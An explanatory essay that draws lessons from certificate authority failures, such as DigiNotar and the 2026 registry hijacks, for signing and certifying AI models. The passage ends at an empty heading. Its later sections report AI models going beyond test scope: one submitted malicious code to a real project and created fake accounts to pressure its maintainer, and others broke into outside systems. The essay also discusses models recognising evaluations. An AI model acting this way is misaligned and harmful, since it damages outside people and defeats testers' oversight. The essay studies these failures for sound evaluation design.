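# Lessons from certificate authority failures for AI model certificates

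## How certificate chains work and what is now signed about AI models

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a computer can check. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that the server they have reached belongs to the site whose address the user typed. The organisations that sign these certificates, called certificate authorities (CAs), have operated since the 1990s. Some of their failures have been serious. In 2011, for example, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and obtained fraudulent certificates that attackers used against Gmail users in Iran. Software makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the Dutch government took over the company's management.

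AI developers, the hubs that distribute models and the researchers who test them have begun to sign statements about models, for example that a set of files came from a named company or that a model reached a given score. A model certificate is any such statement that its signer expects others to rely on. Model certificates use the same cryptography as web certificates and have some of the same weak points, such as stolen keys and careless signers, so the history of the web's CAs is a reasonable place to look for advice on designing them.

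### From a web address to a root key

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit of the input changes the output completely. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a study of how to authenticate models on graphics processors, lists two properties that make hashes useful for security: it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash, and hard to construct an input that produces a given hash. Someone who knows the correct hash of a file can therefore check a copy of any size, from any source, by recomputing the hash and comparing 64 characters.

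A digital signature lets a party vouch for a hash. The signer holds a private key sk and publishes a matching public key pk. To sign a document m, the signer computes σ = Sign(sk, H(m)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(pk, H(m), σ), which succeeds only if σ was made with sk and the document has not changed since. Verification does not show who holds sk, so the web uses certificates to identify the holder.

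When a user opens example.org, the server sends the site's certificate, a short file containing the domain name, the site's public key, start and end dates, the name of the CA that issued it, and a signature over all of this. The browser is the relying party, the one that accepts the certificate and acts on it. It checks that the name in the certificate matches the name in the address bar and that today's date falls within the permitted period. It then checks the signature using the issuer's public key, which is in a second certificate that the server sends with the first. This second certificate belongs to an intermediate, a key that the CA uses for everyday signing. The CA's root key signed the intermediate's certificate, and the browser verifies that signature too.

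The chain ends at the root certificate, which carries only its own signature. That signature proves nothing, so the browser looks for the root in its trust store, a list of accepted roots that came with the browser or the operating system. If the root is on the list, the browser accepts the intermediate certificate and, through it, the site's key. Anyone can copy a public certificate, so the server must also sign fresh data from the connection with its private key, which someone who copied the certificate would not have. If any check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page.

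Root programs decide which roots go in the trust store. Mozilla, Google's Chrome, Microsoft and Apple each run one. Most users never see the trust store, but their safety depends on every CA in it because, with few exceptions, any of them can sign certificates for any domain name. This is how a break-in at a Dutch CA could endanger users of an American mail service.

### Four kinds of statement about a model

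The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published *Signing ML Artifacts* in 2025. The guidance distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes how the model was made and from what inputs. A property claim attributes some quality to the model, such as a test score. Each ends with "as attested by identity A", because the signature ties the claim to whoever makes it. Secure hardware makes a fourth kind possible, about what a server is currently running.

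NVIDIA's signatures are of the integrity kind. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company uses its own key to sign each model version just before publishing it in NGC, the catalogue from which customers download models. A customer who verifies the signature learns that NVIDIA released exactly these files. The announcement shows the "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature on that copy is good evidence that nobody altered the files after NVIDIA signed them, but it doesn't show what happened to the weights between Meta's training run and NVIDIA's signing.

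Claims about process are meant to fill that sort of gap. Barclay, Preece and colleagues built an early version, described in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021). Scientists signed credentials about the qualities of their datasets, and a signed bill of materials, stored with the model, listed the data that had gone into it. If someone later discredited a dataset, users could trace which models contained it. Software engineers already have standard formats for such claims. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that in-toto represents a supply chain as a series of signed records, one for each step, so that a verifier can check whether the expected steps produced the file, and that SLSA uses the same structure to record how a program was built. Atlas, a research system, attests a model's whole life cycle.

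A working example comes from quantization, the compression of a model's weights into fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The packaging tool ggufpacker fixes the inputs to this conversion and, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), publishes attestations that the same inputs yield the same file, bit for bit, on different machines. The attestations therefore come from ggufpacker, not from the developer who trained the model. Anyone with the inputs can test the claim by repeating the conversion, whereas repeating a training run to test a claim about it is rarely practical. Auditors issue a much looser kind of process certificate. After a months-long outside audit, IBM obtained certification for its Granite family of models under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI development. Such a certificate covers how an organisation works and is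 not tied to any particular file.

The issuer of a certificate for test results may be a hub. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lets a model's page list benchmark scores. Whoever posts a score has to supply only the benchmark, the task and a number, so readers must otherwise take the poster's word for it. Hugging Face vouches for where and how some tests ran by giving their scores a "verified" badge. According to its *Hub documentation*, the badge is only for scores with a valid token, which shows that the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with a particular piece of testing software.

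*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do the same job with hardware when the developer will not show its weights to the auditor and the auditor will not show its questions to the developer. Both parties send encrypted material into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory. The test runs inside, and the hardware signs a record that binds the hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset to the final score. The prototype used Amazon Web Services' Nitro system, and the signing key belonged to Amazon. Testing was much slower in the sealed environment, where a small Llama model compressed to four bits per weight produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

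The prototype also covers what a server is running now. When a user sends a prompt, the answer comes back with a signed record that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the earlier test score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar design for a funding agency, in which the processor hashes the code and weights at start-up and signs the result with a key that chains up to the manufacturer's CA, so the hardware maker is in effect the issuer. Signed records like these matter most for models offered only as an online service, because users don't have the files and so can't hash them.

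### Signing a model's files

NVIDIA's signatures use the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, formalised in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets with one signature.

To sign a model made up of a weights file, a configuration file and a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process), the signing program first computes a hash of each file. Because weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes, it can hash files in parallel and hash portions of a very large file separately. It then writes a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, in a canonical form so that the same files always give the same manifest. It may also derive a single root hash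 from the list, which other documents can use to refer to the whole model. Finally, it signs the manifest. The result is stored in a separate file alongside the model, so the format works for any type of model and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

That separate file has three layers, all of which OMS borrows from earlier software-signing projects. The manifest is an in-toto statement. A DSSE envelope holds the statement and its signature. An outer bundle adds whatever the verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

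To verify a model, a user's software checks the signature, reads the expected hashes from the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares the two lists. The model passes only if every file matches. CoSAI prefers one signed list to a separate signature on every file, partly because separate signatures would allow a new configuration file to end up next to old weights, with both signatures still valid. A list also lets users who need only some of the files check only those.

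OMS is far less prescriptive about keys. A publisher can sign with a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a private or commercial CA, or Sigstore, a service that replaces long-lived keys with short-lived ones tied to an existing login. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates. The choice matters because the format has no counterpart to a root program. CoSAI makes this a principle in what it calls the claimant model, where users decide for themselves whose claims to accept and trust a signer less if it turns out to have made a false claim. This seems workable for a company that takes models from two or three well-known suppliers, but it is much harder for someone choosing among the hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face. On the web, browser makers took over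 this decision from users.

CoSAI also sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, basic artifact integrity, a publisher treats the model as an opaque package and binds its contents to the publisher's identity. At the second, signature chaining and lineage, signatures link a model to what it derives from, so that a user can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model. At the third, publishers attach structured statements about how they made the model and what properties it has, and the user's systems automatically apply rules to those statements, for instance to reject any model trained on data that the organisation does not trust. The NVIDIA signatures fit the first level. OMS has an optional annotations section that could hold the third level's statements, but the section was not yet supported when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format.

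Under the guidance, producers should sign a model as early as possible, ideally as soon as it exists and at the latest when they upload it to a hub, because an insider could tamper with the files between training and publication. Users should verify the signature as late as possible, just before loading the model into memory. A signature made just before publication, as in NGC, protects the model between the catalogue and the customer, but its protection before signing depends on the publisher's internal controls.

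### How far signing has spread

NVIDIA says it has been signing every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major hub to do so. To verify a model, a customer installs an open-source tool, downloads the model and its signature, and fetches NVIDIA's certificate from an NVIDIA server. Browsers instead rely on root certificates already on the user's machine. An attacker who controlled the NVIDIA server could give a first-time visitor a false certificate to match a false model.

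IBM began signing models with Granite 4.0, for which it signed every checkpoint it put on Hugging Face. Under the instructions in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, as they stood in late November 2026, users of Granite 4.2 and earlier check through Sigstore that the signer was a particular IBM email identity. From Granite 5.0 onwards, users instead check a chain of certificates up to a root belonging to DigiCert, a commercial CA, and compare the certificates' fingerprints with those on IBM's page. For its newest models, IBM has therefore gone back to the web's conventional certificate system, which depends on an outside CA. The company still calls model signing experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing uses.

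OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, in which the hub automatically signs each model at upload, using the uploader's account identity, and then displays the model's status. *Case Study* describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle in one place and as an experiment and a prototype in another, so it is weak evidence of routine use. The design is attractive because model authors don't have to do anything new, but it requires more trust in the hub, which confirms the uploader's identity and runs the signing.

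The older signing mechanism on Hugging Face is the signed commit, a signature on an individual change to a model's repository. Without one, anyone with permission to push changes can put someone else's name on them. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* explains that the hub checks each signature against the key in the author's profile and marks valid ones "Verified". *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 2.02 million commits to Hugging Face models during 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those had valid signatures. The researchers could not determine why the others failed, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. In the company's forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user ran the standard checking command and got results that disagreed with the badges on the site.

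These figures predate OMS and provide little evidence about signing by large publishers in 2026. The comparison with other registries is more likely to still hold. In the same year, authors signed 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a registry for Java software, and at most about 1% on Docker Hub and PyPI, which serve containers and Python packages. Maven Central was the only one of the four that required signatures. Even there, 27% of signatures failed verification, nearly always because of problems with public keys, such as expired or missing keys. It seems that requiring signatures can get most files signed without ensuring that the signatures can be verified.

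Signature checking lags behind signing. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model when it reaches a hub, when someone selects it for deployment, and when it is used as input to another training run. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. Usually, a helper program downloads the model from a storage service or hub as each server process starts, and passes it on without verifying it. An attacker who broke into the storage service could replace the weights, and KServe would serve them. Kliukovkin accepts that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but finds that enforcement at the point of download "remains manual". An add-on can verify OMS signatures, but it inspects only processes that an administrator has labelled for it.

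Computing time is one obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it appears. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters and tiny by current standards, took up to 26 seconds on a conventional processor, which is a burden if the check runs before every use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes such methods as impractical at every stage of a large model's life. A single check on arrival can add much less time. Kliukovkin measured an increase of less than 0.1% in delivery time when the program hashes the model while downloading it, against up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards. When this first check is skipped, missing software and habit look like better explanations than computing time.

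Another problem is that many people who run models on their own computers don't use the signed files. They download quantized (compressed) copies, usually made by a third party. In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for such copies, and checked whether an outsider could rebuild the files exactly from what the publisher had recorded. Of the 198 repositories that qualified, none recorded enough. All lacked a description of the software environment used for the conversion, for which GGUF has no field. Some files can still be reproduced if the missing information is supplied. In a trial on four repositories, the researchers filled in two missing settings and then rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. A third party could sign its quantized copy, but the signature would only show who made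 it, and a dishonest third party could validly sign a doctored copy.

### Names and behaviour

When CoSAI (2025) announced its guidance, it predicted that model signing would become as essential to AI as SSL certificates are to web security. The comparison is fair for integrity claims. A web certificate ties a name to a key, a signed manifest ties a publisher to a list of hashes, and in both cases the issuer can be right or wrong about a definite fact. A CA can test control of a domain immediately, for instance by asking the applicant to place a particular file on the site.

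Many of the statements people want about AI models concern behaviour, which is harder to define precisely. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, tested a Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The compressed version scored 51.4% in the sealed environment, and 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on ordinary processors. The researchers attribute these differences to random sampling of the model's answers. The uncompressed version scored 58.9%, and the published figure for the model, with five worked examples in each prompt, was 66.7%. An issuer could honestly sign any of these numbers as the model's score. Schnabl and colleagues' signature identifies which score a certificate refers to by binding it to the exact weights, test code and questions, but a buyer must still decide which score is relevant.

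Broader claims, such as that a model is safe or unbiased, are even further from facts an issuer could look up. CoSAI cautions that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the data and the training. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise would not automatically accept signed build records or inventories as proof that a system is safe. A browser can act on a web certificate without human judgement because the question is narrow, namely whether a key belongs to a name. With a certificate about behaviour, even if the signature is valid, someone has to judge whether the test was good and whether its result applies to the intended use.

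## Checking a claim before signing it

A false statement can have a valid signature, so the value of a certificate depends on what the issuer checked before signing. For most web certificates, a CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain. The check is automatic, takes seconds and follows detailed rules, but in September 2026 attackers passed it for domains belonging to Google.

### How a CA checks control of a domain

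The applicant sends the CA a public key and the name it wants certified, say example.org. The CA replies with a random value and asks the applicant to put it somewhere only the domain's operator should be able to edit. This can be a file on the website or a record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names into server addresses. If the CA finds the value there, it signs the certificate.

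Both versions rely on DNS, since the CA needs it even to find the web server that holds the file. To look up example.org, the CA queries the .org servers to find the domain's authoritative servers, then queries those for the record. Anyone who can change the answers along this path can direct the CA to their own machine and pass the check. An organisation called a registry maintains the list of domains under an ending such as .org or Ghana's .gh, so an intruder there can endanger every domain with that ending.

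Passing the DNS check shows that the applicant controlled the DNS answers at one moment. It doesn't show who the applicant is, or even that anyone owns the name. In *BR Violation Report* (2026), a user complained that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, had issued a certificate for ruparupa.ph even though the .ph registry's website showed the name as unregistered. The user suspected a breach of the rules, but a test of DNS control doesn't require the CA to look up an owner.

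Sometimes the fault is in the issuer's own check. In January 2026 the CA TrustAsia answered questions on a Mozilla discussion list about a validation flaw at LiteSSL, one of its distribution sites. TrustAsia replied in *Regarding the LiteSSL Certificate Issuance Authentication Vulnerability* (2026) that its own CA systems performed all the validation. Such cases, like Symantec's mis-issuance in the 2010s, call for a repaired check or a better-supervised issuer, but neither would have prevented what happened in September.

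### The registry hijacks of September 2026

On 22 September, attackers who had compromised Ghana's .gh registry altered authoritative DNS records and applied for certificates. They did the same with Sierra Leone's .sl on 25 September and American Samoa's .as on 27 September. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries* (2026) reconstructs part of the sequence from the public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. A certificate for youtube.com.gh appeared at 11:03 on 22 September, and one for google.com.gh appeared less than an hour later.

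The Hacker News found 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains, 11 issued by Let's Encrypt and one by ZeroSSL. In the records it reviewed for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as, every other certificate came from Google's own CA. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, a German report based on its own log search, names the same seven domains.

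The total number of unauthorized certificates is less certain. According to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*, the news site iTnews counted 32 by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. In each hijack, most of the certificates dated from a period of about 90 minutes. Cloudflare's CA issued one of the 32, for a domain of another large technology company. CircleID cautions that nobody has independently reproduced the count, and Google has not published one.

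An attacker who holds such a certificate and controls the domain's DNS can send visitors to a copy of the site that their browsers will accept as genuine. Nobody has said publicly whether the attackers did this. Google has not disclosed who they were, how they got into the registries, or whether the registries are now secure. It blocked the certificates in Chrome and had the CAs revoke them. Log searches revealed further victims.

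In *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), Google says it has "no reason to believe" that the CAs did anything wrong. They performed the check that the rules prescribe, using the authoritative source, and correctly found that the applicant controlled the DNS for google.sl at that moment. But the certificate tied Google's domain to an attacker's key, and anyone relying on it would have taken the attacker's server for Google's. An issuer can follow every rule and still certify a false claim, because the rules test for something that usually, but not always, indicates that the claim is true.

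The weakness was not new. In November 2017, *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt* (Cater, 2017) pointed out that Mozilla had just blocked many certificates under Togo's .tg ending, including one for google.tg. A note with the change gave "registry problems" as the reason.

### What the defences can stop

One defence is to repeat the check from several places on the internet and issue the certificate only if the results agree. An attacker who diverts traffic near the CA can deceive a check made from there, but distant locations will still reach the real server. Repetition doesn't help when the checks share a point of failure. The September attackers, for example, had changed the authoritative records, so every location would have received the same false answer.

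CAs nevertheless take the procedure seriously. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) describes a mass revocation on 3 April, made because a supplier's component had not followed the rules when running these multi-location checks. The checks had matched and SSL.com found no incorrect validation, so the revoked certificates were probably true, unlike the September ones, which were false even though the procedure was apparently right.

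Another defence lets the domain's owner limit who may issue. A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record is a line in the domain's DNS such as:

`example.org. IN CAA 0 issue "ca.example.net"`

Every CA must look for a domain's CAA record before issuing a certificate, and must refuse if the record names a different CA. If a domain has no CAA record, any CA may issue for it. In mid-2024, only about 15% of the most popular encrypted websites had one.

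A CAA record is stored in DNS, so an attacker who controls the domain's DNS can delete it or name a different CA. The record can still help after the hijack. CAs may reuse a completed domain check for later certificates, so an attacker who passed one during the hijack could keep requesting certificates after the owner regained control. A restored CAA record blocks those requests if it excludes the CA that holds the old check. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* that Google advises owners to name the permitted customer account as well as the CA, which also blocks an attacker with a different account at the same CA.

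Shorter reuse periods reduce the same danger, because a check is evidence about the day the CA made it and becomes less reliable with age. The Hacker News reports that the current maximum is 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 10 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already limits reuse to 30 days and plans to reduce this to seven hours by 2028.

### Who may sign under a developer's name

On a model hub, the account name at the front of a model's address, as in `examplelab/model-7b`, is the counterpart of a domain name. In the Kaggle trial, the hub signs each upload using the uploader's account identity. Someone with a stolen password would pass this check, just as the September attackers passed the CAs' checks. Someone who had openly registered the lookalike account `example-lab` would also pass.

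Under a CAA-like rule, a developer would first publish a list of the accounts and keys that may sign models under its name. IBM's page of fingerprints for Granite comes close, but users have to find it and compare the fingerprints themselves. CAA requires the issuer to check before issuing a certificate. A hub could similarly fetch the developer's list before signing a model or displaying a badge, and refuse any signer not on it.

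The list should be on the developer's own website, because an intruder in the hub account could rewrite a list kept there. An attacker would then need to take over both the account and the domain. The registry hijacks are a reason not to rely on the website alone, so the hub should keep the last list it saw and notify the developer of any change. The hub could remove a signer at once but wait several days before accepting a new one. A developer whose key was stolen could then remove that key immediately, but might have to wait to publish under a replacement unless the developer had already listed a spare.

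CAA's permissive default is worth changing. If a hub let anyone sign for a developer that hadn't published a list, the rule would protect few people at first. The hub could instead accept only keys that the developer's account had already registered. It should also repeat its checks on a schedule, since companies change owners and employees leave.

A third party who compresses a model should sign the result under their own name and state which model it came from, unless the original developer has listed them as an approved converter. Even then, the check establishes only who may use a name, so claims about how the model was made need separate evidence.

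### One set of weights, one configuration, one test

With claims about behaviour, the issuer also has to decide what the claim is about. Suppose a developer certifies that a model answered 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and the certificate contains the hash of the model's files. A user then compresses the weights to four bits each, which leaves 16 possible values. If the values are spaced s = 0.02 apart, the program replaces each weight w with

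w′ = s × round(w / s).

Compressing a model by rounding its weights to the nearest multiple of 0.02 changes a weight of 0.137 to 0.14. The change is tiny, but the hash no longer matches, so the certificate doesn't apply to the compressed copy.

The model's test score may change too. Suppose that on one question the original model gives the right option a score of 2.31 and a wrong option 2.29. If rounding errors lower the right option's score by 0.03, the model now picks the wrong one. If 40 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, the total falls by 30 to 770. Neither the old certificate nor the new hash shows the new total, so someone has to run the test again. The compressed Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues tested scored lower than the uncompressed one.

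Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, moves each weight by a small step, w′ = w − ηg, where g is the direction that increases the error on the new examples and η sets the size of the step. One step is enough to change the hash, and thousands of steps change the model's behaviour, as intended. The hash doesn't measure how much the model has changed, so a harmless conversion to another file format fails the comparison just as a deliberately sabotaged copy does.

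The opposite error, where the hash matches but the model is different, is easier to miss. Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the program adds to the original weights when it loads them. A user who hashes only the original weights won't detect the adapter. Even an unchanged model's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, the tools it can use, the randomness in its choice of words and any filters around it. A certificate therefore has to record the configuration along with the hash.

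A case from July 2026 shows how much the configuration can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that such tests run under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because that rate was measured under those conditions, it is not an estimate of how the model would behave for an ordinary customer.

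The tester's own record of the configuration can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. An honest tester would have signed "no internet access", and the signature would have been valid although the claim was false. All four tests came from the same supplier, so several laboratories using that supplier's set-up could have agreed and all been mistaken.

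### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Even when the configuration is accurate, a test may not predict well how a model behaves in use. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity, and describes the second kind as still at an early stage. The follow-up to the July incident illustrates the difficulty.

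UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) recounts that in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. The model was continuing from a summary of earlier work, and they added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

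After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. A certificate based on a questionnaire would have been reassuring, even though the model behaved quite differently when it had a task to finish. Five of the six other models in the comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some it depended on how the question was worded.

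Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. A reader who treated these figures as certificates might conclude that Anthropic had largely fixed the problem and that Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 were equally safe.

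The models' written reasoning supports neither conclusion very well. In just 2% of samples, Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test, whereas the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or out of scope. The test could also understate how careful a model is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of samples, and it might be more careful if it believed they were real.

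Other research confirms that models can often recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied separated test prompts from real-use prompts in their internal activity, which suggests that a model can suspect a test without saying so.

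The evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test is weaker than the evidence that they recognise it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than one percentage point between their compliance in the two conditions. It also cites a finding that models' behaviour changes little when they mention being tested. Most models may well behave much the same in both settings, but a certificate is about a particular model, and testers can't rule out a difference for some of the newest ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside tester declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

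### When a proof promises less than it seems to

A mathematical guarantee might seem to avoid these problems. In research on image classifiers, "certified robustness" means a proof that no sufficiently small change to an input will change the model's answer. The aim is to defeat adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. One common method adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts the answers. It then certifies a radius

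r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of copies that receive the most common and second most common answers (adjusted for sampling error), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change smaller than r can alter the most common answer.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users infer much more from a certificate than it proves. The answer may be the same everywhere inside the radius and still be wrong. The image may already be an adversarial example, in which case the certificate applies to the attacker's answer. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer 75% of the time. With two possible answers and σ = 0.5, the formula certifies a radius of about 0.34 around every image, although the classifier is useless. The proof also covers only the kind of change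 it was written for, and may not extend to a rotated image. They worry that a company holding such certificates might neglect its other defences.

The proof is sound, and the complaint is mainly about the gap between what it proves and what people think it means. The same reply applies to certificates about behaviour generally. An issuer can't responsibly sign "this model is safe", but it can sign a statement that files with a given hash, in a stated configuration, produced a stated result on a particular version of a test. A second tester with the same access can repeat the test. If the model's answers involve chance, the issuer can state an acceptable range of results. If publishing the questions would let developers train on them, the issuer can publish a hash of the questions and show the questions themselves only to approved testers.

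Narrow claims leave more for the buyer to judge, as is already true on the web, where a fraudulent shop can get a valid certificate for its own domain. Stating the size of the test also helps. If a model has a true failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a service handling a million comparable tasks a day would fail about 10,000 times a day.

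Observed failures deserve more weight than clean results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated, partly because some models also reason this way in real use. Failures are therefore worth certifying too, although developers have less reason to request those certificates.

### The fields of a model certificate

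Besides the result and the number of runs, a defensible certificate about behaviour needs seven fields.

| Field | What the issuer should enter | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | One hash covering the weights, tokenizer, configuration files and any adapter | Taking a compressed, fine-tuned or altered copy for the tested model |
| Configuration | Standing instructions, randomness settings, tools, internet access and safety filters | Applying a result to a different set-up |
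| Test and version | Name and version, with hashes of the questions and scoring program | Comparing scores from different tests with the same name |
| Date | When the test ran, even if signing came later | Presenting an old result as new |
| Tester | Who ran the test and who built its environment | Counting tests with a shared fault as independent |
| Access given | Answers only, or also the model's reasoning, weights or internal activity | Reading much into a clean result from a tester who could see little |
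| Expiry | The last day on which anyone should rely on the result without a new check | Relying on a test that newer attacks have overtaken |

If a model is available only as an online service, the provider usually has to supply the hash. The certificate should make clear that the hash came from the provider, unless secure hardware has confirmed which files were running.

Checks on AI models go out of date differently from checks on web domains. A domain can change hands overnight, which makes an old check wrong. A test result for fixed weights remains an accurate record of the test, but it becomes less useful as people discover new attacks and connect the model to new tools. A certificate might reasonably last a year for a general knowledge score, but a few months would be safer for resistance to attack. A certificate for an online service should lapse as soon as the provider changes the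 model.

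## Protecting the keys that sign certificates

An outsider who can sign with an issuer's key can bypass its checks. In 2011 intruders took over DigiNotar's signing systems and issued certificates in its name. Keys can also be exposed without an intrusion. In April 2025 eMudhra, an Indian CA, created eight private keys that anyone could work out from its public certificates in under a second, and nobody reported them for about 18 months.

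### DigiNotar, 2011

A Dutch notary founded DigiNotar in 1998. By 2011 it had about 50 employees, and its customers included notaries and the Dutch government. Intruders broke into the company's systems in June 2011. On 10 July one of them used those systems to issue a wildcard certificate for Google. Browsers would accept it for any address ending in google.com.

Such a certificate is most useful to someone who controls other people's network connections. When a user in Iran tried to open Gmail, the attacker could divert the connection to another machine, present the certificate and sign with the matching private key. The browser would find DigiNotar's root in its trust store and show no warning. If the machine passed the traffic on to the real Gmail, the user's mail would work normally while the attacker read it.

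The Dutch government appointed the consultancy Fox-IT to investigate. Fox-IT identified 300,000 Iranian Gmail users as the main target and suspected that Iran's government was responsible. The known total of fraudulent certificates eventually reached at least 531, including some for Yahoo and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing.

DigiNotar's silence made the damage worse. According to its parent company, VASCO, DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July but did not tell the public. The fraud came to light about 40 days later, on 28 August, after users of several Iranian internet providers ran into certificate problems. Chrome rejected a fraudulent certificate for Google's sites because it had a built-in list of the keys those sites could use, but this protection covered only Google's domains. By then DigiNotar could not guarantee that it had revoked every fraudulent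 certificate, so browser makers stopped accepting any of its certificates.

At first, browser makers exempted the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for the Dutch state, because the Dutch authorities believed the intruders had not reached the systems that issued them. Fox-IT then found traces of the intruders on those systems too. On 3 September the government withdrew its assurance that the certificates were safe and took over DigiNotar's operations. The company went bankrupt later that month.

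In Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a consultant who worked for DigiNotar in the 1990s argues that attackers are unlikely to carry a CA's keys out of the building and more likely to reach them from outside, over the network. The consultant describes a data centre whose perimeter still had anti-tank obstacles from the Second World War, but physical security was not the weak point. DigiNotar's intruders did not need a copy of the key, because they could use the company's systems to sign certificates.

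### eMudhra's one-byte keys

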